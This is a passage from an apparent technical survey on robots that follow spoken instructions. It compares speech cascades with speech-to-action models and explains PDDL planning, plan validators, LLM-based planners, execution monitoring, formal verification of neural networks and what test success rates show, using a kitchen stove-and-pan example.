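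Judging from the success rates, there seem to have been about 39 trials per type of task, so chance could explain a gap of 4.5 percentage points. In an unfamiliar scene the order reversed, with 62.2 percent for the text model and 55.1 percent for VLAS, though chance could explain that gap too. The text model seems to have received correct typed instructions, so a full cascade would probably do somewhat worse. Even so, nearly all of the benefit came from the lookup, which works with either kind of model.

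A cascade can therefore carry identity in a separate field next to the words:

```
words:    please pick up my cup
speaker:  Anna
profile:  Anna owns the blue cup
```

An operator can read this record and notice if the system has mistaken Ben for Anna. A program can also use it, for example to accept requests about the stove only from adults. Developers could add a field for tone, but they would have to choose the labels beforehand. A label such as "urgent" wouldn't distinguish a cook in a hurry from one who has just burned a hand.

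### Sounds that have no words

Some useful sounds aren't speech. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HEAR, a robot system that listens while it works. Its simulated tasks include waiting for a microwave to beep, following the sound of boiling water and judging a material by the noise it makes on contact. In two further tasks, the robot has to respond to the prosody (rhythm and melody) of a person's reply or to a spoken interruption. A trial counts as a failure if the robot finishes the task before the relevant sound occurs, even if the result looks right.

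HEAR moves in action chunks, and on a real arm it can take about 2.3 seconds to respond to a new sound. A short beep may be over before its next decision, so HEAR keeps a running memory of recent sound. It succeeded in 81 percent of simulated trials, and in 70 percent across four tasks on the real arm. Nie and colleagues report that it outperformed a version that relied on a speech recogniser.

That comparison reveals little about spoken commands, because HEAR receives its main instruction as text and the important sound in five of the seven simulated tasks contains no words to transcribe. A fairer comparison would add a sound detector that writes entries such as "microwave beep, 14:02:07", which would still be available when the robot next made a decision. This would work less well for pouring water, because the label "pouring" doesn't indicate when the cup is nearly full.

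Nie and colleagues describe RoboOmni as a system that infers what a person wants from dialogue and surrounding sounds. For example, someone might mutter about dinner while a pot boils over, without giving a command. A transcript would include the muttering but omit the hiss of the pot, which gives the robot its reason to act.

HEAR also shows that a system can use sound directly and still produce some text. Along with its movements, it writes a short record of its current stage, for example that it is waiting and listening for a beep.

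### What disappears with the transcript

If a robot using a cascade carries a pan over a laptop, an engineer can check the log to see whether the recogniser transcribed the request incorrectly or the fault came later. With a speech-to-action model, the engineer has only the recording, which doesn't show how the network processed it.

Billa's study shows how a transcript helps trace an error to either the recogniser or the language model. When Ultravox and its cascade both gave the same wrong topic for a news story, the transcript was correct in 81 percent of cases. In those cases the fault was in the language model, and a better recogniser would not have helped. In a different task, the recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada.

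Zhao and colleagues examined VLAS's failures on the personalised tasks and found that the errors followed a consistent pattern. They inferred from this that the model had probably understood the instructions but failed to carry them out. The inference is reasonable, but VLAS produced no written record of its interpretation to confirm it.

The speaker also loses the chance to correct a mistake before the robot moves. A cascade can display or speak its transcript, and a cook who hears "Take the can to the sink" can object straight away. ELLSA, the conversational model described earlier, can explain why it refuses a request, but it was not trained to repeat each request before acting.

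Without a transcript, software also has no text to check. In a cascade, a simple program can search the transcript for "stove" or "knife" and ask for confirmation. Such rules are crude and would miss "kill the heat", but they are easy to write and test. A speech-to-action model gives the program only audio and motor commands, and by the time the commands show that the hand is heading for the stove, the robot is already moving.

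### A transcript on the side

A developer could try to get these benefits back by producing a transcript while the robot model continues to work from the sound. The transcript could come from a separate recogniser, from Whisper's decoder attached to the encoder the model already uses, or from the model itself.

Before its robot training, VLAS reached a word error rate of 2.79 percent, or about one mistake in every 36 words. At that rate, if errors occurred independently, about 40 percent of requests as long as the 18-word kitchen request would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower. Many mistakes would be harmless, but losing "off" or "away" could reverse the meaning.

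The figure may not apply to the finished robot, either. Learning to control the arm changed the language model's weights, and Zhao and colleagues don't report whether VLAS could still transcribe speech afterwards. Commands spoken across a noisy kitchen are also harder to recognise than the audiobook recordings in that test.

Even a perfect side transcript would only partly make up for the loss, because it would not show whether the robot model had used the words. Before its robot training, VLAS correctly answered 62.0 percent of typed questions about images but only 50.8 percent of spoken questions from the same benchmark. A model can therefore transcribe speech well and still use it less effectively than text.

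Pang found a more direct sign of the same problem. Using the output of Whisper's encoder, a simple classifier correctly identified which spatial word a person had spoken in 64.2 percent of cases. After the aerial-image model had trained only on drawing boxes, the same test on its own speech vectors succeeded in 39.1 percent, where chance was 20 percent. In such a model, a transcript made from the encoder's output would include words that the later layers had largely lost.

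Text taken from deeper inside the network is closer to the decision but less accurate. Billa translated the last layer of Ultravox into words and passed them to a second copy of Ultravox's language model. Only about a third of these words appeared in the true transcript. The copy's answers still agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox's on sorting news stories by topic, but agreement fell to 0.14 on judging whether a review was positive and to 0.25 on common-sense questions. Billa suggests that small words such as negations had been lost. Text of this quality might preserve "pan", "sink" and "laptop" from the kitchen request but not the instruction to keep two of them apart.

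In another experiment, Billa deleted the parts of the network's activity that predicted text. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, which Billa takes as proof that the models rely on an internal transcript. The fall looks too large to support that conclusion. One task, judging whether a review is positive, has only two possible answers, so a model that had lost only the words should still be right about half the time. The deletion also applied while the model was writing its answer, so it may have destroyed the model's ability to write one.

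Developers could instead give the side transcript to the robot model as an additional input, but errors in the text could then mislead the model. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a recording and a transcript with one altered detail, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats", and told them to trust the recording. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the false text in 16.6 percent of cases. When Billa replaced the sound with a transcript of the recording, so that the model had to choose between two texts, it followed the false one in only 1.6 percent of cases.

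In a test on English and Japanese recordings, making the model write its own transcript first increased the share of answers that followed the false text from 19 to 33 percent. A warning that the text had been deliberately corrupted reduced the share to 3.8 percent. If robot models behave the same way, a mistake in the side transcript could override a word that the network would otherwise have recognized correctly.

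Since VLAS accepts typed as well as spoken instructions, a developer could also run it twice, once on the sound and once on the side transcript, and compare the movements. If they differed greatly, the robot could stop and ask the speaker. Zhao and colleagues did not try this. Running VLAS twice would require about twice the computation and would miss any mistake that both runs made.

The link between text and movement is strongest when the robot reads the transcript back, waits for the speaker to agree and then acts on the confirmed words. This loses the faster start that Nan and colleagues measured and turns the system back into a cascade, although the robot model could still receive the sound as an extra input.

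## How a symbolic plan is built and checked

A confirmed transcript establishes only what the speaker said. In a hybrid pipeline, a planner then works out what the robot will do before it moves. A program called a plan validator can check the plan by simulating it step by step and reporting any unmet precondition or goal, or any violated constraint. The validator needs a written description of the kitchen, the robot's actions and the request.

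### The kitchen request as a planning problem

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define a planning problem by its objects, the facts that can be true of them, the available actions, an initial state, a goal and a set of constraints. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. The effects of an action add facts to the state or delete them. In the simplest case, where the effects don't depend on further conditions, action a turns state s into a new state s′:

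s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The formula removes the facts the action deletes, then includes the ones it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to a final state. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state just before it, the final state satisfies the goal, and the whole sequence of states satisfies the constraints.

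PDDL splits this information between two files. The domain file describes what the robot can do in any kitchen:

```
(define (domain kitchen)
  (:requirements :typing :constraints)
  (:types item place - object  appliance - place)
  (:predicates (lit ?a - appliance) (off ?a - appliance)
               (at ?i - item ?p - place)
               (holding ?i - item) (moved ?i - item) (hand-free))

  (:action turn-off
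    :parameters (?a - appliance)
    :precondition (and (lit ?a) (hand-free))
    :effect (and (off ?a) (not (lit ?a))))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?i ?p) (hand-free))
    :effect (and (holding ?i) (moved ?i)
                 (not (at ?i ?p)) (not (hand-free))))

  (:action place
    :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
    :precondition (holding ?i)
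    :effect (and (at ?i ?p) (hand-free) (not (holding ?i)))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which a planner replaces with real objects. The action "place" covers carrying the item to its destination as well as putting it down. The problem file describes one request in one kitchen:

```
(define (problem pan-to-sink)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects pan - item  stove - appliance  sink - place)
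  (:init (lit stove) (at pan stove) (hand-free))
  (:goal (and (off stove) (at pan sink)))
  (:constraints (sometime-before (moved pan) (off stove))))
```

The last line represents the word "then". It uses PDDL3, which *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposed so that users could state conditions on the whole sequence of states. In the previous version, a goal could refer only to the final state. PDDL3 constraints describe states and not actions, so a user cannot write "turn-off before pick" directly. The kitchen domain therefore includes the fact "moved", which becomes true when the robot picks something up.

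Mantenoglou and colleagues work with five kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Meaning | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | The robot never holds a knife |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The robot visits its charger during the task |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The robot holds the pan only once |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier one | The stove is off before the pan moves |
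| sometime-after φ ψ | If φ is true in a state, ψ is true then or later | If the refrigerator is open, it is closed later |

The sometime-before rule is weaker than a listener might expect. A plan that never moves the pan satisfies it even if the stove stays on, so the goal has to list "off" separately. The rule also requires only one earlier state in which the stove was off, so it would still be satisfied if someone relit the burner before the robot picked up the pan. A stricter version would forbid every state in which the robot holds the pan while the stove is lit. The word "then" doesn't show which rule the speaker wants, so whoever translates the request has to choose.

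Neither file includes the laptop. A programmer could add a rule that the pan must never be near it, but none of the three actions changes a fact called "near", so the validator would pass every plan whatever path the arm took.

### Running the validator by hand

The correct plan has three actions. Starting from the initial state, a validator checks each action's preconditions and then applies its effects:

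| State | Action just completed | Facts that are now true |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | None | lit(stove), at(pan, stove), hand-free |
| s₁ | turn-off(stove) | off(stove), at(pan, stove), hand-free |
| s₂ | pick(pan, stove) | off(stove), holding(pan), moved(pan) |
| s₃ | place(pan, sink) | off(stove), at(pan, sink), hand-free, moved(pan) |

All the preconditions hold, and s₃ contains both parts of the goal. The pan first counts as moved in s₂, and the stove was already off in s₁, so the plan also satisfies the constraint.

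Now suppose the planner leaves out the first action:

| State | Action just completed | Facts that are now true |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | None | lit(stove), at(pan, stove), hand-free |
| s₁ | pick(pan, stove) | lit(stove), holding(pan), moved(pan) |
| s₂ | place(pan, sink) | lit(stove), at(pan, sink), hand-free, moved(pan) |

The robot could carry out both actions, because neither has a precondition about the stove. The constraint fails in s₁ because moved(pan) is true there, but off(stove) is not in s₀, the only earlier state. The goal fails too, because off(stove) is missing from s₂.

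Which failure appears in the report depends on the order of the checks. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, use a verifier that looks first for format errors, such as an undefined action, then for broken preconditions, broken constraints and an unmet goal. It reports only the first failure it finds. Applied to the kitchen, this procedure would give the following results:

| Plan | Result | Reason |
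|---|---|---|
| turn-off, pick, place | Success | All checks pass |
| pick, place | Safety violation | The pan moves in s₁ and the stove was not off earlier |
| pick, place, turn-off | Safety violation | Same reason, although the final state satisfies the goal |
| pick, turn-off, place | Precondition violation | The robot needs a free hand to turn the knob |
| turn-off | Goal failure | The pan is still on the stove |

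The third plan shows why the constraint is needed. It ends with the stove off and the pan in the sink, so it would pass a check of the goal alone.

A single simulated run is enough to verify the plan because the model allows only one initial state and one outcome for each action, so the run covers every case in the model. One run of Speech-π0.5 would not be enough, because it starts each movement from random numbers.

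### How a planner finds the steps

A classical planner starts with the initial state, tries the actions whose preconditions hold, and continues from the resulting states until it reaches the goal. The kitchen problem has eight reachable states, and the ordering rule excludes the three in which the pan has moved while the stove is lit. Without the rule, a planner that looked only for the shortest plan could return either *turn-off, pick, place* or *pick, place, turn-off*, since both have three actions.

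Many planners don't accept constraints directly, so a compiler first rewrites each constraint as extra preconditions and effects. For the ordering rule, the method of Mantenoglou and colleagues would add a fact, "seen-off", that becomes true once the stove has been off. It would then add this precondition to "pick":

(?i = pan ∨ moved(pan)) → seen-off

The part before the arrow is the condition under which the pan would count as moved after the action. The robot can therefore pick up the pan only if "seen-off" is already true. Older compilers first write out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects. An action that lifts a tower of two blocks would need 2,450 copies in a problem with 50 blocks. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoid this copying by adding conditions to the general action, as in the line above.

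Search becomes harder as the number of objects grows. Ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements of stacks. Xu and colleagues tested the planners Fast Downward and OPTIC on 41 block-stacking problems with 10 to 50 blocks. The planners often reached the 300-second time limit on the larger problems, although they solved some large problems faster than smaller ones.

### Two jobs for a language model

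A request such as "Turn the stove off, then take the pan to the sink" must be translated into a problem file before a planner can use it. In LLM+P, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, a person supplied the domain file, a large language model wrote the problem file, and a classical planner solved it. If the planner works correctly, its plan is valid for that file, so any misunderstanding of the request must be in the translation.

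In the other arrangement, the language model writes the plan itself and a validator checks it. This avoids a long search and lets the model work from ordinary sentences, but the model may not produce a valid plan at all. SLoSa trains small models to do this on a robot's own computer.

Xu and colleagues built the training data for SLoSa by solving each problem with a classical planner and then adding a rule that the plan broke. They kept the problem only if another plan could reach the goal and obey the rule, so every example required the model to change its behaviour. In the kitchen example, they might start with the plan that turns the stove off last and then add the ordering rule.

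The models first learned to copy verified plans. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which they wrote four plans for each problem and the verifier scored them. A valid plan scored 1 and an unreadable one −1. Broken preconditions, broken constraints and unmet goals scored in separate ranges between these extremes, with the exact score depending on progress towards the goal. If d₀ is the length of the shortest plan from the start and d₁ the length from the state where the plan went wrong, progress is approximately:

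φ = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

For the kitchen plan that leaves out the stove, d₀ is 3. The violation occurs when the robot lifts the pan, and from there two actions would reach the goal, so φ is 0.2. Safety violations score between −0.6 and −0.4, and this one would score −0.48.

Three models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, trained on four planning domains, wrote valid plans for 70.5 to 76.0 percent of 200 test prompts from those domains. Without this training, all three scored zero, mostly because they formatted their output badly or chose actions whose preconditions weren't met. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 31.0 percent, but neither had trained on these domains, and Xu and colleagues did not let any model write out its reasoning first. The results show that training on a domain helps, but they don't measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 plan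 when they can reason first.

Few plans in these results count as safety violations. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.5 percent, but 73 percent of its plans broke a precondition, and the verifier never checked those plans against the constraints. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the model obeyed the constraints.

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model only on problems without safety rules. 17.5 percent of its plans reached the goal, and 80 percent of those broke a rule stated in the prompt. When they trained it on problems in which the rule changed the solution, 59.5 percent of its plans reached the goal, and 0.8 percent of those broke a rule. Learning to reach goals did little to teach the model to follow constraints.

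A language model trained to write plans may not be able to handle new kinds of task. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9 percent of new problems in those domains but for none of the problems in two unfamiliar domains. Its performance also dropped sharply when meaningful names were replaced with arbitrary symbols, although the problems stayed the same. A larger model might do better, but a model like this one would need new training data to work in a new domain, while a classical planner needs only a new domain file.

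### Checking a plan while the model is still reasoning

A validator can reject a bad plan, but the language model then has to produce a better one. With up to three rounds of feedback from the validator, the success rate of one trained SLoSa model rose only from 74.0 to 77.5 percent. In the remaining cases the system had no acceptable plan, so the robot would not move.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, allow earlier checks. In a companion paper, *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) paused such models at words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait" or "alternatively". On a separate branch, they asked the model to write down the plan implied by its reasoning so far, and the validator VAL checked it. The original reasoning could then continue unaffected.

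This monitor showed that models sometimes reach a valid plan but still fail. On problems about moving passengers by lift, the largest model failed 32 times out of 100, and in 27 of those cases it had already reached a valid plan. The models were also poor at detecting errors. Across all five domains, they revised an unsafe intermediate plan at the next check only about a third of the time.

SafeInferCom uses the results to decide whether to intervene. If the intermediate plan is valid, the system stops the model and returns that plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the system gives the model the validator's error message, and if the same error appears in three checks in a row, it prompts the model to rethink its approach. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the system lets the model continue.

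Xu and colleagues tested SafeInferCom on 500 problems with three DeepSeek models of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of valid final plans:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Feedback after each complete plan, up to three rounds | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Feedback during reasoning | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
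| Both kinds of feedback | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

Combining both kinds of feedback worked best, but it couldn't make up for a weak planner. The smallest model still failed four times out of five. Most violations in these benchmarks were broken preconditions, so the results provide little evidence about the extra safety rules that SLoSa studied.

Fast Downward solved all 500 problems. A classical planner is the better choice for problems of this size when a good domain file exists. Xu and colleagues see more use for SafeInferCom in settings such as VirtualHome, a household simulator that has a way to check plans but no ready-made classical planner. There, both kinds of feedback raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20 to 69 percent.

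### Reading, changing and approving a plan

A person who reads the plan before the robot moves can also change it. A cook who notices the wrong pan in the plan, for example, can correct that step and have the validator check the new version.

Adding a rule gives more control than changing one step, because the rule applies to every plan the planner considers. Suppose there are glasses in the sink and the cook adds a rule that the sink must be empty before the pan goes in. If the domain includes an action for removing the glasses, the planner can add it to the plan. If not, the planner reports that no plan exists, and the cook learns of the problem before the robot drops a heavy pan onto the glasses.

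Some rules should apply to every request, so Gerevini and Long allow constraints in the domain file. Their examples include legal requirements and operating procedures. They also allow preferences, which a plan may break for a stated penalty. A household could make it a strict rule never to leave the stove on, and make avoiding the hallway a preference.

Most people can't write these rules in formal notation. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) translates them from everyday language. A language model extracts the rules from a request, turns them into temporal logic and translates them back into English. The user confirms or corrects each rule and sets its strictness with a slider. A separate program, a model checker, tests the proposed plan against the rules. If the plan breaks any, the checker reports them and the language model tries again, up to three times in all.

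Twelve people used VeriPlan and three reduced versions to plan a week's schedule, a dinner or the movement of family members through a hospital. They rated the full system significantly higher than a language model alone for output quality (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but not for ease of use. The study involved no robot, and the ratings measure what people thought of the plans, not how many were correct.

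The ratings also fell when participants could not review the translated rules, even though the model checker was still running. Five participants gave up on that version after one or two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they could not correct the translation, so the model checker was testing against the wrong rules.

The sliders would need more care on a robot. In Lee and colleagues' system, a rule with a lower setting is less likely to be included in each check. One participant set the rule that nobody walks through the hospital alone to 70 percent. That might be reasonable when exploring possible schedules, but a robot should not skip any of its checks that the stove is off.

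### When a valid plan is wrong

A validator's guarantee covers only the problem it is given. In the SafeInferCom paper, Xu and colleagues say theirs does not cover mistakes in interpreting the task, omissions from the model, or failures of perception or physical execution. They also assume that the validator itself works correctly.

A misheard word can change the goal without making the plan invalid. If the recogniser turns "pan" into "can", the translator writes a goal with the can in the sink. The planner then produces turn-off(stove), pick(can, counter), place(can, sink), and every check passes because the validator has only the incorrect goal to compare the plan with.

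Errors in the initial state are harder to spot. Suppose the camera system mistakes a lit stove for one that is off and puts off(stove) in s₀. The two-step plan that failed earlier now passes, because the stove is recorded as off both before the pan moves and at the end. The robot leaves the burner on, and the plan looks reasonable to anyone who trusts the initial state.

Errors can also enter when a rule is translated from English into a formula. One example in VeriPlan's published rule templates states that a robot should keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The printed formula instead has the robot clean until it finishes or its battery is not dead. A robot with a charged battery would satisfy this without cleaning anything. A user shown the rule in English could catch the mistake only if the translation back into English preserved it.

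Other errors come from facts that nobody put in the model. Xu and colleagues tested SLoSa on a desktop robot arm that stacked blocks. In 30 trials, the verifier accepted 19 plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or the stack became too tall for it to reach. A planner could avoid the second problem if the domain included the arm's maximum height. Inaccurate placement is a failure of the skill, which did not produce the effect stated in the plan.

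The verifier rejected the other 11 plans before the arm could try them, but the system as a whole completed fewer than half of the trials.

### Checking again during execution

Execution monitoring is the usual remedy for a skill that fails. After each action, the robot compares the facts it expected with those it observes. If off(stove) is not true after turn-off(stove), the robot can try the knob again or ask for help before it touches the pan. The robot can make this comparison because a written plan includes the expected result of each step.

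If the situation has changed, the system can replan from the observed state or repair the part of the plan that no longer works. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) lists outside events as one reason an action's preconditions can fail during execution. CAPE, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), was an early system that used language models for repair, proposing corrective actions when a precondition was not met. In VirtualHome, people judged 49.63 percent of CAPE's plans correct, compared with 28.89 percent of SayCan's.

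A monitor that checks only preconditions can miss a broken safety rule. If someone relights the stove after the robot has turned it off, the preconditions of "pick" still hold, because the pan is on the stove and the robot has a free hand. The sometime-before rule is also satisfied, because the stove was off earlier. The robot would stop only if the programmer had written the stricter rule against holding the pan while the stove is lit and had the monitor check it continuously.

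Monitoring also requires a way to turn camera images into facts. *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024) uses a scene graph, in which each node is an object and each edge is a relation such as "on" or "in". The system checks each action against the graph before accepting it. If a cup is on a plate, for example, the robot must move the cup first. The system then updates the graph to show the expected result and checks the next action. When an action fails the check, a language model receives an explanation and proposes another.

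This feedback raised the success rate for stacking blocks from 35 to 65 percent, but lowered it from 73 to 65 percent for spoken-style instructions such as "Move pan to the stovetop." Ekpo and colleagues partly blame errors in the scene graph, which can keep the system from detecting a real violation. A false relation could also make the system reject a correct action. GPT-4V, which produced the graphs, got every object and relation right in every block scene but in only 65 percent of the kitchen scenes. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. When given correct graphs, the system found a successful plan in nearly every case.

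VeriGraph checks every step of a plan before the robot moves, using the predicted result of each action. On the real robot, Ekpo and colleagues carried out the finished plans without checking the scene again. To catch a knob that slipped or a pan that fell, the system would need a new image and a new graph after each action. Even then, a camera model that misclassified a lit stove as off might repeat the error, so a separate sensor on the stove would be a more independent check.

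## What can be verified when the output is motor commands

A plan validator can check the order in which a robot turns off the stove and moves the pan because the plan and the rule use the same vocabulary. The rule is written in terms of off(stove) and moved(pan), and each action's definition lists which of these facts it changes. A speech-to-action model takes in audio samples and pixels and outputs numbers that mean something like "3 millimetres left, rotate 2 degrees, keep the gripper closed". None of these commands is labelled as turning off a stove, so the validator has no listed effects to simulate.

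To state the same rule for such a model, an engineer would have to define the facts in physical terms. The stove might count as off when its knob is within 5 degrees of the off position, and the pan as moved when it is more than a centimetre from where it started. The engineer would also need a model of the physics, to predict how each command changes the kitchen and whether the gripper slips on the knob. Since the network receives images, the calculation needs a model of the camera as well. One step of the robot's behaviour would then be:

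s(t+1) = f( s(t), π( g(s(t)), speech, z ) )

Here s is the physical state of the kitchen, g the camera model, π the network, z any random numbers it uses to generate a movement, and f the physics. Verifying the rule means showing that the pan never moves before the stove is off, whatever the permitted starting state, recording of the request or value of z.

A hybrid pipeline also relies on a camera system and a model of the physics, but the model is a few lines of preconditions and effects that a programmer can write by hand. These lines leave out everything that happens during an action.

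### Proving bounds on a network's output

Engineers can prove some statements about a neural network on its own. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the question as follows, where N is the network, P a condition on its inputs and Q a description of bad outputs:

∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

Any such input x is a counterexample. If none exists, the network behaves correctly on every input that P covers. P usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't try them one by one and instead calculates bounds on the output for a whole set of inputs at once.

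Suppose a tiny network sets the speed y of a robot's hand from its position x, which runs from −1 at the left edge of a table to 1 at the right edge:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Over the full range of x, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts y between 0 and 2 and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1 because h₁ and h₂ are never positive together, but the calculation doesn't account for this. If the verifier splits the range at zero, h₁ is always 0 on the left half and h₂ is always 0 on the right half. The upper bound on y is then 1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

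The best current verifiers refine both steps. They bound each part of the network with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, and they keep splitting until they have proved the property for every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. Each round of splitting can double the number of pieces. The general problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes extremely long in the worst case.

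### The networks that verifiers can handle

An annual competition shows how far these methods reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verifiers on shared problems and hardware. In the table, a verifier has solved a problem if it either proved the property or found a counterexample:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by the best verifier |
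|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Holds throughout a bounded set of states | 12 of 12 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to that of a simpler model | 60 of 60 |
| Recognizing indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Label stays the same after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label stays the same after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
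| Generating road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Distance shown stays close to the distance requested | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers did well on the large image generators, which have only five inputs. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change.

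Transformers, the type of network used in VLAs, are harder to verify. Some of the image generators use them, but those networks have only five inputs. The two networks in the benchmark for vision transformers on photographs have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut the number of layers and attention heads because larger versions would have been too difficult to verify. The two networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

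π0, the model from Black and colleagues, has about 3.3 billion parameters. That is 24 times as many as the largest network in the competition and about 43,000 times as many as the larger of these two transformers. A verifier would also have to carry its limits through ten runs of the action expert, and they would tend to get looser each time. Corsi and colleagues consider VLAs far beyond the reach of existing verifiers. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) similarly notes that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of simple types. It expects future methods to give up some of the strength of today's guarantees in order to handle larger models.

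Better verifiers would still need a useful description of the inputs. In the indoor recognition task, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a camera on a robot's wrist may move half a metre while the arm carries a pan. For speech, an engineer could define the inputs as all recordings that differ from an original by a tiny amount at each moment. That set would include the original with a faint hiss added, but not the same sentence in another accent, which changes nearly every reading in the waveform. None of the benchmarks in the competition lists speech as its application.

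The taxiway task suggests a way around this. There, an image generator sits in front of the controller and takes four numbers that describe the aircraft's position, its heading and the surroundings. The verifier works with those numbers instead of thousands of pixels. An engineer could do the same with a speech synthesizer and vary its pitch, speed and accent. The proof would cover only voices that the synthesizer can produce, and the verifier would still have to handle the VLA behind it.

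Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once while solving 3,164 problems. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues had to set special rules for counterexamples so close to a limit that rounding could change the answer.

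### Verifying a small part of the controller

Corsi and colleagues make verification possible by changing the robot's design. In their system, FEARL, a large model processes the images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles, and it chooses the action.

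Verification covers only the small network. A typical property would be that the network never outputs a command to drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The property has to hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so a misheard instruction cannot invalidate it.

In three simulated settings, the method certified between 78.9 and 99.4 percent of the small network's possible inputs as safe, in 23 seconds to 55 minutes. One version used SmolVLA, an existing VLA, as the large model and reached 91.2 percent. A runtime filter covers the remaining inputs. The certificate is slightly weaker than a full proof because the method relies on sampling. The target is 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified region is unsafe.

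These robots chose among three or four driving actions, which is much simpler than controlling an arm. The approach could still suit the laptop rule if a sensor reliably measured the distance between the pan and the laptop. It does not cover rules that depend on recognizing objects, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of not placing a glass near the edge of a table. They also leave more complex rules about the order of events to future work. The proof does not establish whether the robot understood the request.

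### What 500 trials without a failure show

Developers of VLAs therefore rely on testing. Suppose a robot carries out the kitchen request 500 times without once moving the pan too early. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

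p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

The robot could still fail in about 0.6 percent of cases, or once in 167 requests. A household that made ten requests a day might see a failure every two or three weeks. The limit falls slowly as the number of trials grows:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
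| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Corsi and colleagues make the same point about systems that must work 99.999 percent of the time, and say that testing them enough is infeasible.

The calculation applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 500 trials were divided equally among ten tasks, each task would have 50 trials, and the limit for each task would be 5.8 percent. Repeating a trial with the same kitchen layout and recording adds less information than running a new one, because the results are not independent.

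Speech adds many more conditions to test, because a spoken instruction, unlike a typed one, varies with the speaker's accent, pace and distance from the microphone, and with any noise or other voices in the room. Ten accents, five noise levels and the presence or absence of a second talker make 100 combinations. If 500 trials were spread evenly, each combination would get only five, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of 45 percent. Testers could use fewer trials if they assumed that some conditions don't interact, for example that noise affects all accents equally, but they would need evidence for this.

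The tests of VLAS and Speech-π0.5 described earlier cover few of these conditions. Their success rates also measure whether the robot completed the task, so a benchmark that checks only where the pan ends up would count a trial as a success even if the pan passed over the laptop.

### What a success rate leaves out

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) criticize these benchmarks more broadly in *Position*, whose full title states that VLAs "cannot be verified to perform physical reasoning". They use "verified" to mean showing that a particular ability, and not something else, explains a model's success. The term doesn't refer to formal proof here.

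The paper divides a VLA's work into two parts. Semantic mapping identifies the objects and the goal, while physical action decision chooses movements that suit the weight, friction and shape of the objects. If z_sem stands for the meaning of the scene and the request and z_phys for these physical properties, Chen and colleagues argue that developers implicitly assume:

π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

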